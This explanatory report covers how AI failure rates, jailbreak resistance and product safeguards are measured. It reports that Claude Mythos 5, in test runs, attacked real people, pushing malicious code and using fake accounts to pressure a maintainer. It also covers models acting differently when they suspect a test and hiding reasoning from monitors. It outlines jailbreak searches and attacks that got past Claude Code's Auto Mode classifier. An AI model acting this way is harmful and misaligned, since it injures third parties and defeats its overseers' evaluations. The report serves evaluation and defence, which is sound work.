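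Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much smaller probabilities by training the altered model to produce the event. Their method, unlike that of Angell and colleagues, does not need examples of the event to start from. For simple events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. On GPT-2, the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues also tested the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores small changes to sampled text, and it never found events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

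Importance sampling fails if the altered model produces the event mostly in one way and rarely in other ways that the original model uses. The estimate is then usually too low, and it occasionally jumps when one of the rare cases is sampled and given an enormous weight. Yang and colleagues could check for this because they chose events with known probabilities. Their larger model had only about 2.6 billion parameters, and nobody can run the same check on a billion-to-one failure in a leading commercial model.

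### Automated auditing

Estimating a probability requires knowing which behaviour to look for. Automated auditing uses language models to search for unwanted behaviour, including behaviour that no attacker is trying to provoke. This search is broader than that of GPT-Red, which pursues an attacker's specified goals. The research organisation Transluce trains investigator agents to write inputs likely to bring out a behaviour that a tester describes. In Anthropic's Petri, one model holds simulated conversations with the tested model and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic's Bloom generates many scenarios for a single behaviour and reports how often it appears.

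These auditing tools choose scenarios in which problems are likely, so the share of audited conversations that go wrong is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate the weights. For an audit, calculating them would require knowing how often each scenario occurs in real use, which is rarely possible. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss more common ones.

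A judge's flags also need checking, because most of them can be false alarms when the behaviour is rare. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four leading models and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research. That result puts an upper limit on the estimated rate of sabotage in the scenarios they tested, but not in others.

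Another kind of audit searches existing records. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. It found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

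Finding known incidents again is a useful check on a search, but four incidents are too few to show that the search rarely misses any. A search that detected only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. New incidents might also be harder to detect than those people had already noticed.

### Replaying one incident

Finding a serious failure in an audit doesn't show how often it would happen again. In July 2026, AISI tested how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge with internet access enabled and some safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across several models. In ten runs, the model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

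Nine of 43 runs is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. One such case in 43 is consistent with a true rate from 0.06% to 12%, so the original runs give little evidence of whether such cases are rare or common.

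AISI therefore recreated the situation in simulation and ran it repeatedly. In the terms of Jones and colleagues, this measures the elicitation probability of one situation, but not how often similar situations arise in use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in the replays, so the original attack was not a fluke. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

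Replays also let researchers change one detail and measure its effect. AISI (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall when Mythos 5 was told that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody could be hurt, but it is not conclusive, because the model might not have believed what it was told.

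Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often stated that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The lower attack rate alone cannot settle this, because either could produce it.

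### When a model suspects a test

More runs reduce error from chance. If Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised action in 90 of 430 runs, the confidence interval would have narrowed to about 17% to 25%. But more runs do not reduce bias, a difference between test conditions and ordinary use that affects every run in the same direction.

A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test creates such a bias. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. The expected result is then

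measured rate = s × (failure rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (failure rate when not suspicious).

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, and fails in 0.01% of those runs and 1% of the others. The measured failure rate is about 0.05%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate there is close to 1%, or about 20 times as high. Testing a million runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

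The 96% in this example is the share of test cases in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, as reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The model may have considered this without believing it, and the figure does not measure how much the suspicion changed its behaviour. The failure rates in the example are invented.

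A tester could try to avoid the bias by counting only runs in which the model showed no suspicion. With 1,000 runs, that would leave about 40. If none of those failed, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 7.5% on the failure rate. Those 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways, such as being easier or shorter.

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working. For the best earlier model it had tested, the limit was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026, a Chinese news report on the findings). Both results make the absence of written suspicion weaker evidence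 that a model suspected nothing, though neither shows that models hide their suspicions in practice.

Anthropic examines a model's internal state to look for suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't write down. cheema (2026) recounts in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. A model that always notices tests but behaves the same way regardless would introduce no bias.

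A model may behave better when it suspects a test, which would make the measured failure rate too low. But Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the targets were simulated, so suspicion could also make the rate too high. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. A model may also mistakenly conclude that it is in a simulation during ordinary use, as Mythos 5 did when its targets were real people.

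Measuring the effect requires an experiment that changes whether the model believes it is being tested but keeps the task the same. One attempt was to tell Mythos 5 that its target was real. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage to match the queries. Such tests might also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

Wu and Hilton propose a more ambitious approach for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. A tester would define a distribution that gives some probability, however small, to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the chance that an input drawn from it leads to a catastrophic action. Methods that can estimate this chance without finding an example of the failure would be particularly useful. So far, researchers have tried them only on very small models and single-token outputs.

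## Tests of products and models in service

Most people use a language model through a product, such as a chat website, a programming tool or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). The company that runs the product adds safeguards that the model alone doesn't have. Besides filters, rate limits and account bans, these can include safety instructions in the system prompt and monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

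Filters reduce the chance that each attempt succeeds. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts and a filter independently misses 5% of those answers, 0.05% of attempts succeed, and an attacker needs about 2,000 attempts on average instead of 100. But the two kinds of error may well be related, because wording that disguises a harmful request may get it past both the model and the filter. In that case, the filter adds much less protection.

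Account bans limit the number of attempts instead. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the account closed with probability b, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p / (p + b).

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker with one account has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, however long they continue. Without bans, that chance would approach 100% as attempts accumulated. An attacker who can open ten accounts has about a 61% chance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get a new account. A test on an account that the company has agreed not to close measures the success rate per attempt but not the ban rate.

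The company can also replace the model, retrain a filter or rewrite the system prompt at any time, so a test of a product describes one version on one date.

### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A jailbreak rate measured on Mythos 5.2 therefore doesn't apply to Fable 5.2.

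Safeguards can also change which model answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the first version, states that Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and it gives an attacker a second model to target. According to the software blogger paddo, in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model. If so, a tester who examined only Fable 5.1's own answers would have missed every successful attack, although the attacker would have received only a weaker model's answers.

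Filters also block harmless work. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the pre-release tests of both products, says the company chose a wide safety margin because the model's hacking ability had increased. It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though how reassuring that is depends on how hard the testers searched.

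Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than through the API with no system prompt. An attacker can choose the API, so a result from the website would understate what that attacker could get.

A test of the model alone can also exaggerate the risk. After incidents in which Claude took harmful actions during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said that its products have safeguards that would have added a layer of defence. That is plausible, but replaying the incidents without those safeguards cannot show how much they would have helped.

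Summaries of system cards also need care, because one card may contain many tests. For Mythos 5, Anthropic highlighted the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that the card gave this little prominence under a reassuring headline. Both claims can be true if they refer to different tests.

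### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, not with competitors' models. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard comparing several companies' models under the same set of attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of harmful requests in one area. The five areas were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

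They first collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, public code and online forums. These could be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. To save money, the researchers tried each chosen combination on only eight requests per area. Combinations that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full set of 72.

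Half of the 360 requests stated a harmful purpose openly. The other half asked for specific technical information, and outside experts reviewed these to remove any with an ordinary legitimate use. This reduces the ambiguity that Zaremba and colleagues found in reworded requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
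|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two figures come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They are statistical lower limits on the cost of finding such a jailbreak, if one exists. For cyberattacks alone, finding one for Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $24. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

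Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random search, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of success rates. A developer could therefore use an inexpensive random search to find the areas that need the most work.

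The zeros are good evidence that these techniques rarely defeat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations means that probably no more than about 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. Among 100 million combinations, there could still be up to 300,000.

Errors by the automated judge probably made all the counts too low. On 600 responses that people had labelled, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If it made errors at the same rates for every attack, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would have a measured rate of about 58% and fail to qualify. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. The judge's miss rate is less certain for Claude and GPT models, because attacks on the earlier versions used in this check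 rarely succeeded. The judge did not assess whether the harmful instructions were correct.

In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned at a medium level, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used their highest. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have made Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol easier to break and doesn't explain why they were the most resistant.

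None of the attacks adapted to a model's responses. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because they cost much more to run, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most resistant models. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 was unbreakable. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) had already covered a jailbreak of it in June. A jailbreak can work on fewer than 75% of requests, or use a technique outside FAR.AI's collection.

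### A minimum standard and later results

FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers would make sure that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend meeting it with independent filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal state, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing attacks in combination. They argue that the standard is reasonable because other companies already use defences that meet it.

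A model that fails the standard is vulnerable to public techniques that need few resources, which is a serious weakness. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, and may become weaker still if developers train on the listed techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic added filters to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks in its tests of the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But the leaderboard tested each product as a whole, so its results don't separate the effect of the filters from that of the model's training.

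A new version of a model can be safer in one area but not in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more, and the random search found more of them overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

Another index partly supports FAR.AI's ranking. In August, the security vendor F5 (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. A later, undated edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, places Grok 4.7 third, so the results for Grok 4.5 may be weak evidence about its successors.

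### Open-weight models and the route an attacker would choose

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request sent without a jailbreak, so a test with plain requests alone would have found no failures. Three simple attacks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area tested, and almost anyone could have broken the model within a day. One attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted online for the previous version. It took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time, and the other two took about 45 and 150 minutes.

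The researchers used DeepSeek's own API, where the company could still add filters. It cannot add them to copies people have already downloaded, so filters on the developer's service offer little protection against an attacker who can run a copy of an open-weight model elsewhere.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index is meant to test each model as a motivated attacker would use it, so closed models are tested through their developers' own services and open-weight models on local computers without safety classifiers. A gap between an open and a closed model on this index may therefore come from the filters, the models' training or both.

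The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. Its score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. The refusal rate is a single percentage, so it does not show how quickly a model's resistance would fall with repeated attempts.

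### Claude Code's Auto Mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask permission first. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier decides whether to allow each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. veganmosfet (2026) explains in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* that the classifier receives the actions Claude proposes but not the material they return, which might contain instructions meant to mislead the classifier. A separate check scans that material for prompt injections and warns Claude about them.

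Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares Auto Mode's classifier with human approval. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed level. People may be more careful with their own computers than in a paid study, but in ordinary use they approved 97% of requests.

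Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto Mode. Users chose which mode to use, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of work they did in each.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier directly by inserting harmful actions into records of real programming work. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement is evidence that the classifier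 had learned more than the examples it was given, though a 7% miss rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying.

### Zero successes in 720 runs

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a separate test of prompt injections. The testers wrote 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times on every model. They had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not among those tested. They also ran the attacks on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

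Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded but not ASR@10, the share of scenarios in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. The totals still limit what ASR@10 could be. For GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review, 5.83% of 720 attempts is 42 successes, which could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

| Agent | Added safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success in ten |
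|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto Mode | 0% | 0% |
| Claude models, average | None | 0.09% | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Automatic review | 5.83% | Between 7% and 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None | 19.03% | Between 19% and 100% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review cut the success rate per attempt by more than two-thirds. The test provides almost no evidence of how much Auto Mode helps Claude, because the attacks hardly ever worked without it. Their average success rate without Auto Mode was 0.09% over three models, which corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be due to chance.

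The comparison between the companies is also limited because both agents used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The test covered the versions available on 17 July, and OpenAI had released a new version of its review system by the time Anthropic published the results.

The upper bound on the success rate after zero successes depends on how many trials were independent. If all 720 runs on a model were independent, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.4%. But each scenario was run ten times. If an attack either always works or never works, nine of its ten runs add no information, which leaves 72 independent trials and a bound of about 4%. Models respond partly at random, so the repeated runs probably add some information, and a realistic bound lies between the two figures. Testing three Claude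 models does not triple the evidence, because they all faced the same 72 scenarios.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. A new attack designed specifically for Opus 5 in Auto Mode could succeed more often than either bound. Nasr and colleagues had already broken 12 published defences by designing attacks for each one.

### Targeted attacks on Auto Mode

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, soon developed such an attack. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes how he asked Claude to summarise a web page that he controlled. The page led Claude to download a collection of files, one of them malicious. Claude refused to run a program supplied with the files and wrote its own, which activated the malicious file when Claude ran it. An attacker could then run code on the user's computer.

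The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the researcher tried three variants five times each and that they succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, or three or four times out of five. So few runs make these percentages very imprecise, since three successes in five are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even the bottom of that range is far above 4%, so the attack clearly belongs to a different population from the 72 scenarios. The percentages describe the finished attack and do not measure the effort of developing it.

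The commissioned test was a poor guide to Rehberger's attack. Planted instructions succeeded against unprotected Claude models in 0.09% of attempts, and the classifier missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. If those errors were unrelated, about one attack in 10,000 would get past both. But each step of Rehberger's attack looked harmless, which gave both Claude and the classifier little reason to stop it. When one method defeats two layers for the same reason, multiplying their error rates greatly overstates the protection they provide together.

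The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) at first described the attack as a prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that it was not a classic one. Claude never followed malicious instructions from the page, but the page created a situation in which Claude's own reasonable decisions caused harm. On that view, the attack is consistent with the finding of zero successful prompt injections. But it shows that the finding was too narrow to establish that Auto Mode is safe, because an attacker who wants to run code on someone's computer can use methods that don't count as prompt injection.

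Researchers have also broken Auto Mode with true prompt injections. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that spreads hidden instructions through the source code of a software library. When someone asks an agent to check the library for security problems, the attacker can run code on that person's computer. The attack worked against Claude Code in Auto Mode and Codex with automatic review, both in their standard configurations. The affected Claude models included Sonnet 5, which had resisted all 720 attempts in the commissioned test. The brief presents a proof of concept, so it does not show how often the attack would succeed.

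The classifier sometimes made matters worse. Willison notes that in a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but Auto Mode blocked the command. A test that counts only successful attacks would miss this failure, because the failure affects how much damage an attack does after it succeeds.

Anthropic told Rehberger that Auto Mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic also acknowledges in its announcement that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to important systems. Rehberger recommends running such agents in an isolated environment and monitoring them, and Willison agrees. A successful attacker can do much less harm if that environment contains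 no passwords or private files and has limited network access, although isolation doesn't make an attack less likely to succeed.

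## Arguments about what the results imply for a deployed model

People who agree on how often a model fails can still disagree about whether a company should release it. Some argue that attackers will eventually find any possible failure, so training alone cannot make a model safe. Others want failures to take more effort to cause than realistic attackers will spend. A third group judges a model by the harm that follows from its failures, because only a few of the attacks counted as successes do serious harm.

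### If a failure is possible, someone will find it

If each attempt has the same chance of success, however small, repeated attempts will eventually succeed. That alone proves little about a real service, because success can take a very long time. If the chance is one in a billion, an attacker who makes one attempt per second needs about 32 years on average.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers can raise a low p by using a longer prompt. They treat a model's text as a mixture of a badly behaved source, with weight α, and a well-behaved source, with weight 1 − α. Safety training makes α small, but when a prompt contains text that the badly behaved source is much more likely than the well-behaved one to produce, the model shifts towards continuing as the badly behaved source would.

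The proof needs two main assumptions. Each additional sentence of such text must multiply the odds in favour of the bad source by at least e^β on average, for some β above zero, and the bad source must behave badly after any prompt. There is then a prompt of about

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences that makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad source, where ε is the remaining gap on a scale from −1 to 1.

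If α is 1 in 100 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the attack needs five sentences. If training makes α 100,000 times smaller, it needs seven. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. A developer who generates 100 responses and shows only the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence to the attack.

The theorem concerns the length of a prompt, not the number of attempts, and it doesn't give an attacker a way to find the prompt. The proof assumes a prompt made of sentences drawn from the bad source, which attackers cannot access directly. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this. As a substitute, they used sentences from a copy of Llama 2 13B that they had trained to behave badly, and a few of these were enough to reverse the original model's behaviour. The experiment tested traits such as agreeableness, not whether the model would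 give dangerous technical help.

Wolf and colleagues assume that a model is a mixture containing a part that stays bad after every prompt. Anyone can describe a model as a mixture, but a real model may not contain such a part, and they leave this question to future work. Their guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes, and only if the model's parameters stay fixed and it has no other safeguards.

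*Mission Impossible* (2024), another theoretical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable, defines a jailbreak as a prompt that raises the chance of a harmful answer above some threshold p, because an attacker then needs about 1/p attempts to get one. An attacker can therefore make up for a weaker prompt with more attempts.

Adding a filter does not restore a guarantee of safety. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering harmful prompts or responses can be computationally intractable. Like the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, this result limits what a developer can promise in the worst case, but it does not show how often attackers will get past an existing filter.

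Companies have largely accepted the conclusion. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance, and expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually. It therefore uses several layers of defence and tries to limit any remaining jailbreaks to narrow ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly describes a combination of training, blocking and monitoring.

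### Making success too expensive

If perfect resistance is impossible, a developer can still try to increase the effort an attack takes until most attackers give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this argument for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

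A developer can measure effort in time instead of attempts. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many answers each person has obtained against the hours they have spent evading safeguards. Experts estimate how long novices would persist, and a risk model combines their estimates with the red-team results to estimate how much the AI adds to the risk that exists without it.

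Suppose a harmful project needs 60 answers and a novice can use three a day. With an unprotected model, the project takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds a day per answer, the project takes 80 days. If 30% of people who start would persist for 20 days but only 5% would persist for 80, the safeguards stop five-sixths of those who would otherwise have finished. The attack success rate would still be 100%, because anyone who kept going would get every answer.

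*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters developed at Anthropic, argues that safeguards reduce risk most when the harm takes many steps. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting usable help with each of 20 independent steps, the chance of getting help with all of them is about one in a million. The 50% must be the chance of success after all the retries the attacker can make, and the calculation fails if one jailbreak works for every step.

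The weakest part of the argument is the link between effort and risk. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. An estimate for novices also provides little reassurance about a state or a well-funded criminal group.

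### Counting harm instead of successes

Many responses counted as successful attacks are harmless. In a blind check of 500 responses, Biroli found that only 14% of the jailbreaks counted by one automated judge on Qwen 2.5 3B were harmful, compared with 79% for another judge. Even a correct count gives an insult the same weight as a working cyberattack.

Anthropic proposed a way to grade such differences when it restored access to Claude Fable 5 after a government suspension. Its draft scale rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools is rated 0, whatever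 its other scores.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, that jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks in November. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rating resembles the scores that security researchers already give to software flaws.

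Anthropic judges a jailbreak's harm against existing tools, including other widely available models. The drawback is that a competitor's weak safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak on a strong model. If every developer does this, each will see a weakness they all share as minor. The full title of FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the related point that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model.

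Companies also have a reason to grade jailbreaks leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers usually assess the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and that admitting a serious one damages their reputation. They support Anthropic's published scale but want an independent organisation to do the grading.

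Harm also depends on who receives the answer. A security professional testing a client's network and a criminal attacking it may ask for the same thing, and a model often can't tell them apart. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded in an essay that AI safety is not a property of models. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* grants that some protections belong in the surrounding system or the setting where the model is used, but argues that others work best in the model. For instance, once people can download a model, changes to the model may be the only protection its developer can still provide.

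### What account bans change

The price of replacement accounts determines how much protection bans give. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p = 0.001), and that after each failure there is a 2% chance (b = 0.02) that the service bans the account. The chance that one account succeeds before a ban is

p / [p + (1 − p) × b] = 0.001 / 0.02098, or about 4.8%.

Each account lasts about 48 attempts on average before it is banned, and has a 4.8% chance of producing a success. A determined attacker with 100 fresh accounts therefore has a 1 − (1 − 0.048)^100, or about 99%, chance of at least one success. The bans do make success more expensive, because the attacker uses up about 21 accounts per success on average. That comes to about $210 if a new account costs $10, or about $10,500 if identity checks raise the price to $500.

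The result changes if the service links accounts through shared payment details or devices, or through similar requests. In the table, each ban is assumed to have some chance of exposing all of the attacker's other accounts, which the service then closes.

| Chance that a ban exposes the other accounts | Chance of success with 100 accounts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 4.8% |

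Linking new accounts to banned ones helps a great deal even when it is unreliable, because the attacker has to avoid detection after every ban. It can also get innocent people banned if they share a device or network with an attacker.

Bans protect much less when p is high. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With those values of p and a 2% ban rate, one account would have a 42% chance of success with Astra and a 75% chance with Neon. A novice's chances would be lower, because Gray Swan takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions. The published rates are also averages, so the chance would be lower on the hardest requests.

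### Reused jailbreaks and open-weight models

A reusable jailbreak needs to be found only once, whereas the calculation for bans assumes that every success requires a new search. Suppose that someone needs 10,000 attempts to find a jailbreak that works 80% of the time, and shares it with 1,000 people who each want ten answers. Those 10,000 answers take another 12,500 attempts, so the total is 2.25 attempts per answer. Most users of the jailbreak make too few failed attempts for a ban to be likely.

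How much this matters depends on the attack. The random alterations in Hughes and colleagues' experiment often failed when the researchers sent them again, so they would probably be of little use to other attackers. Other jailbreaks are far more reliable. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that this Chinese open-weight model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% when they added the same short text to each one. A tester who sent only direct requests would have estimated that an attacker needs hundreds of attempts to get each harmful answer.

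Rare jailbreaks also matter because attackers can reuse them. FAR.AI's random and expert searches found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. Once someone shares such a jailbreak, the low success rate of earlier searches no longer indicates how likely other attackers are to succeed.

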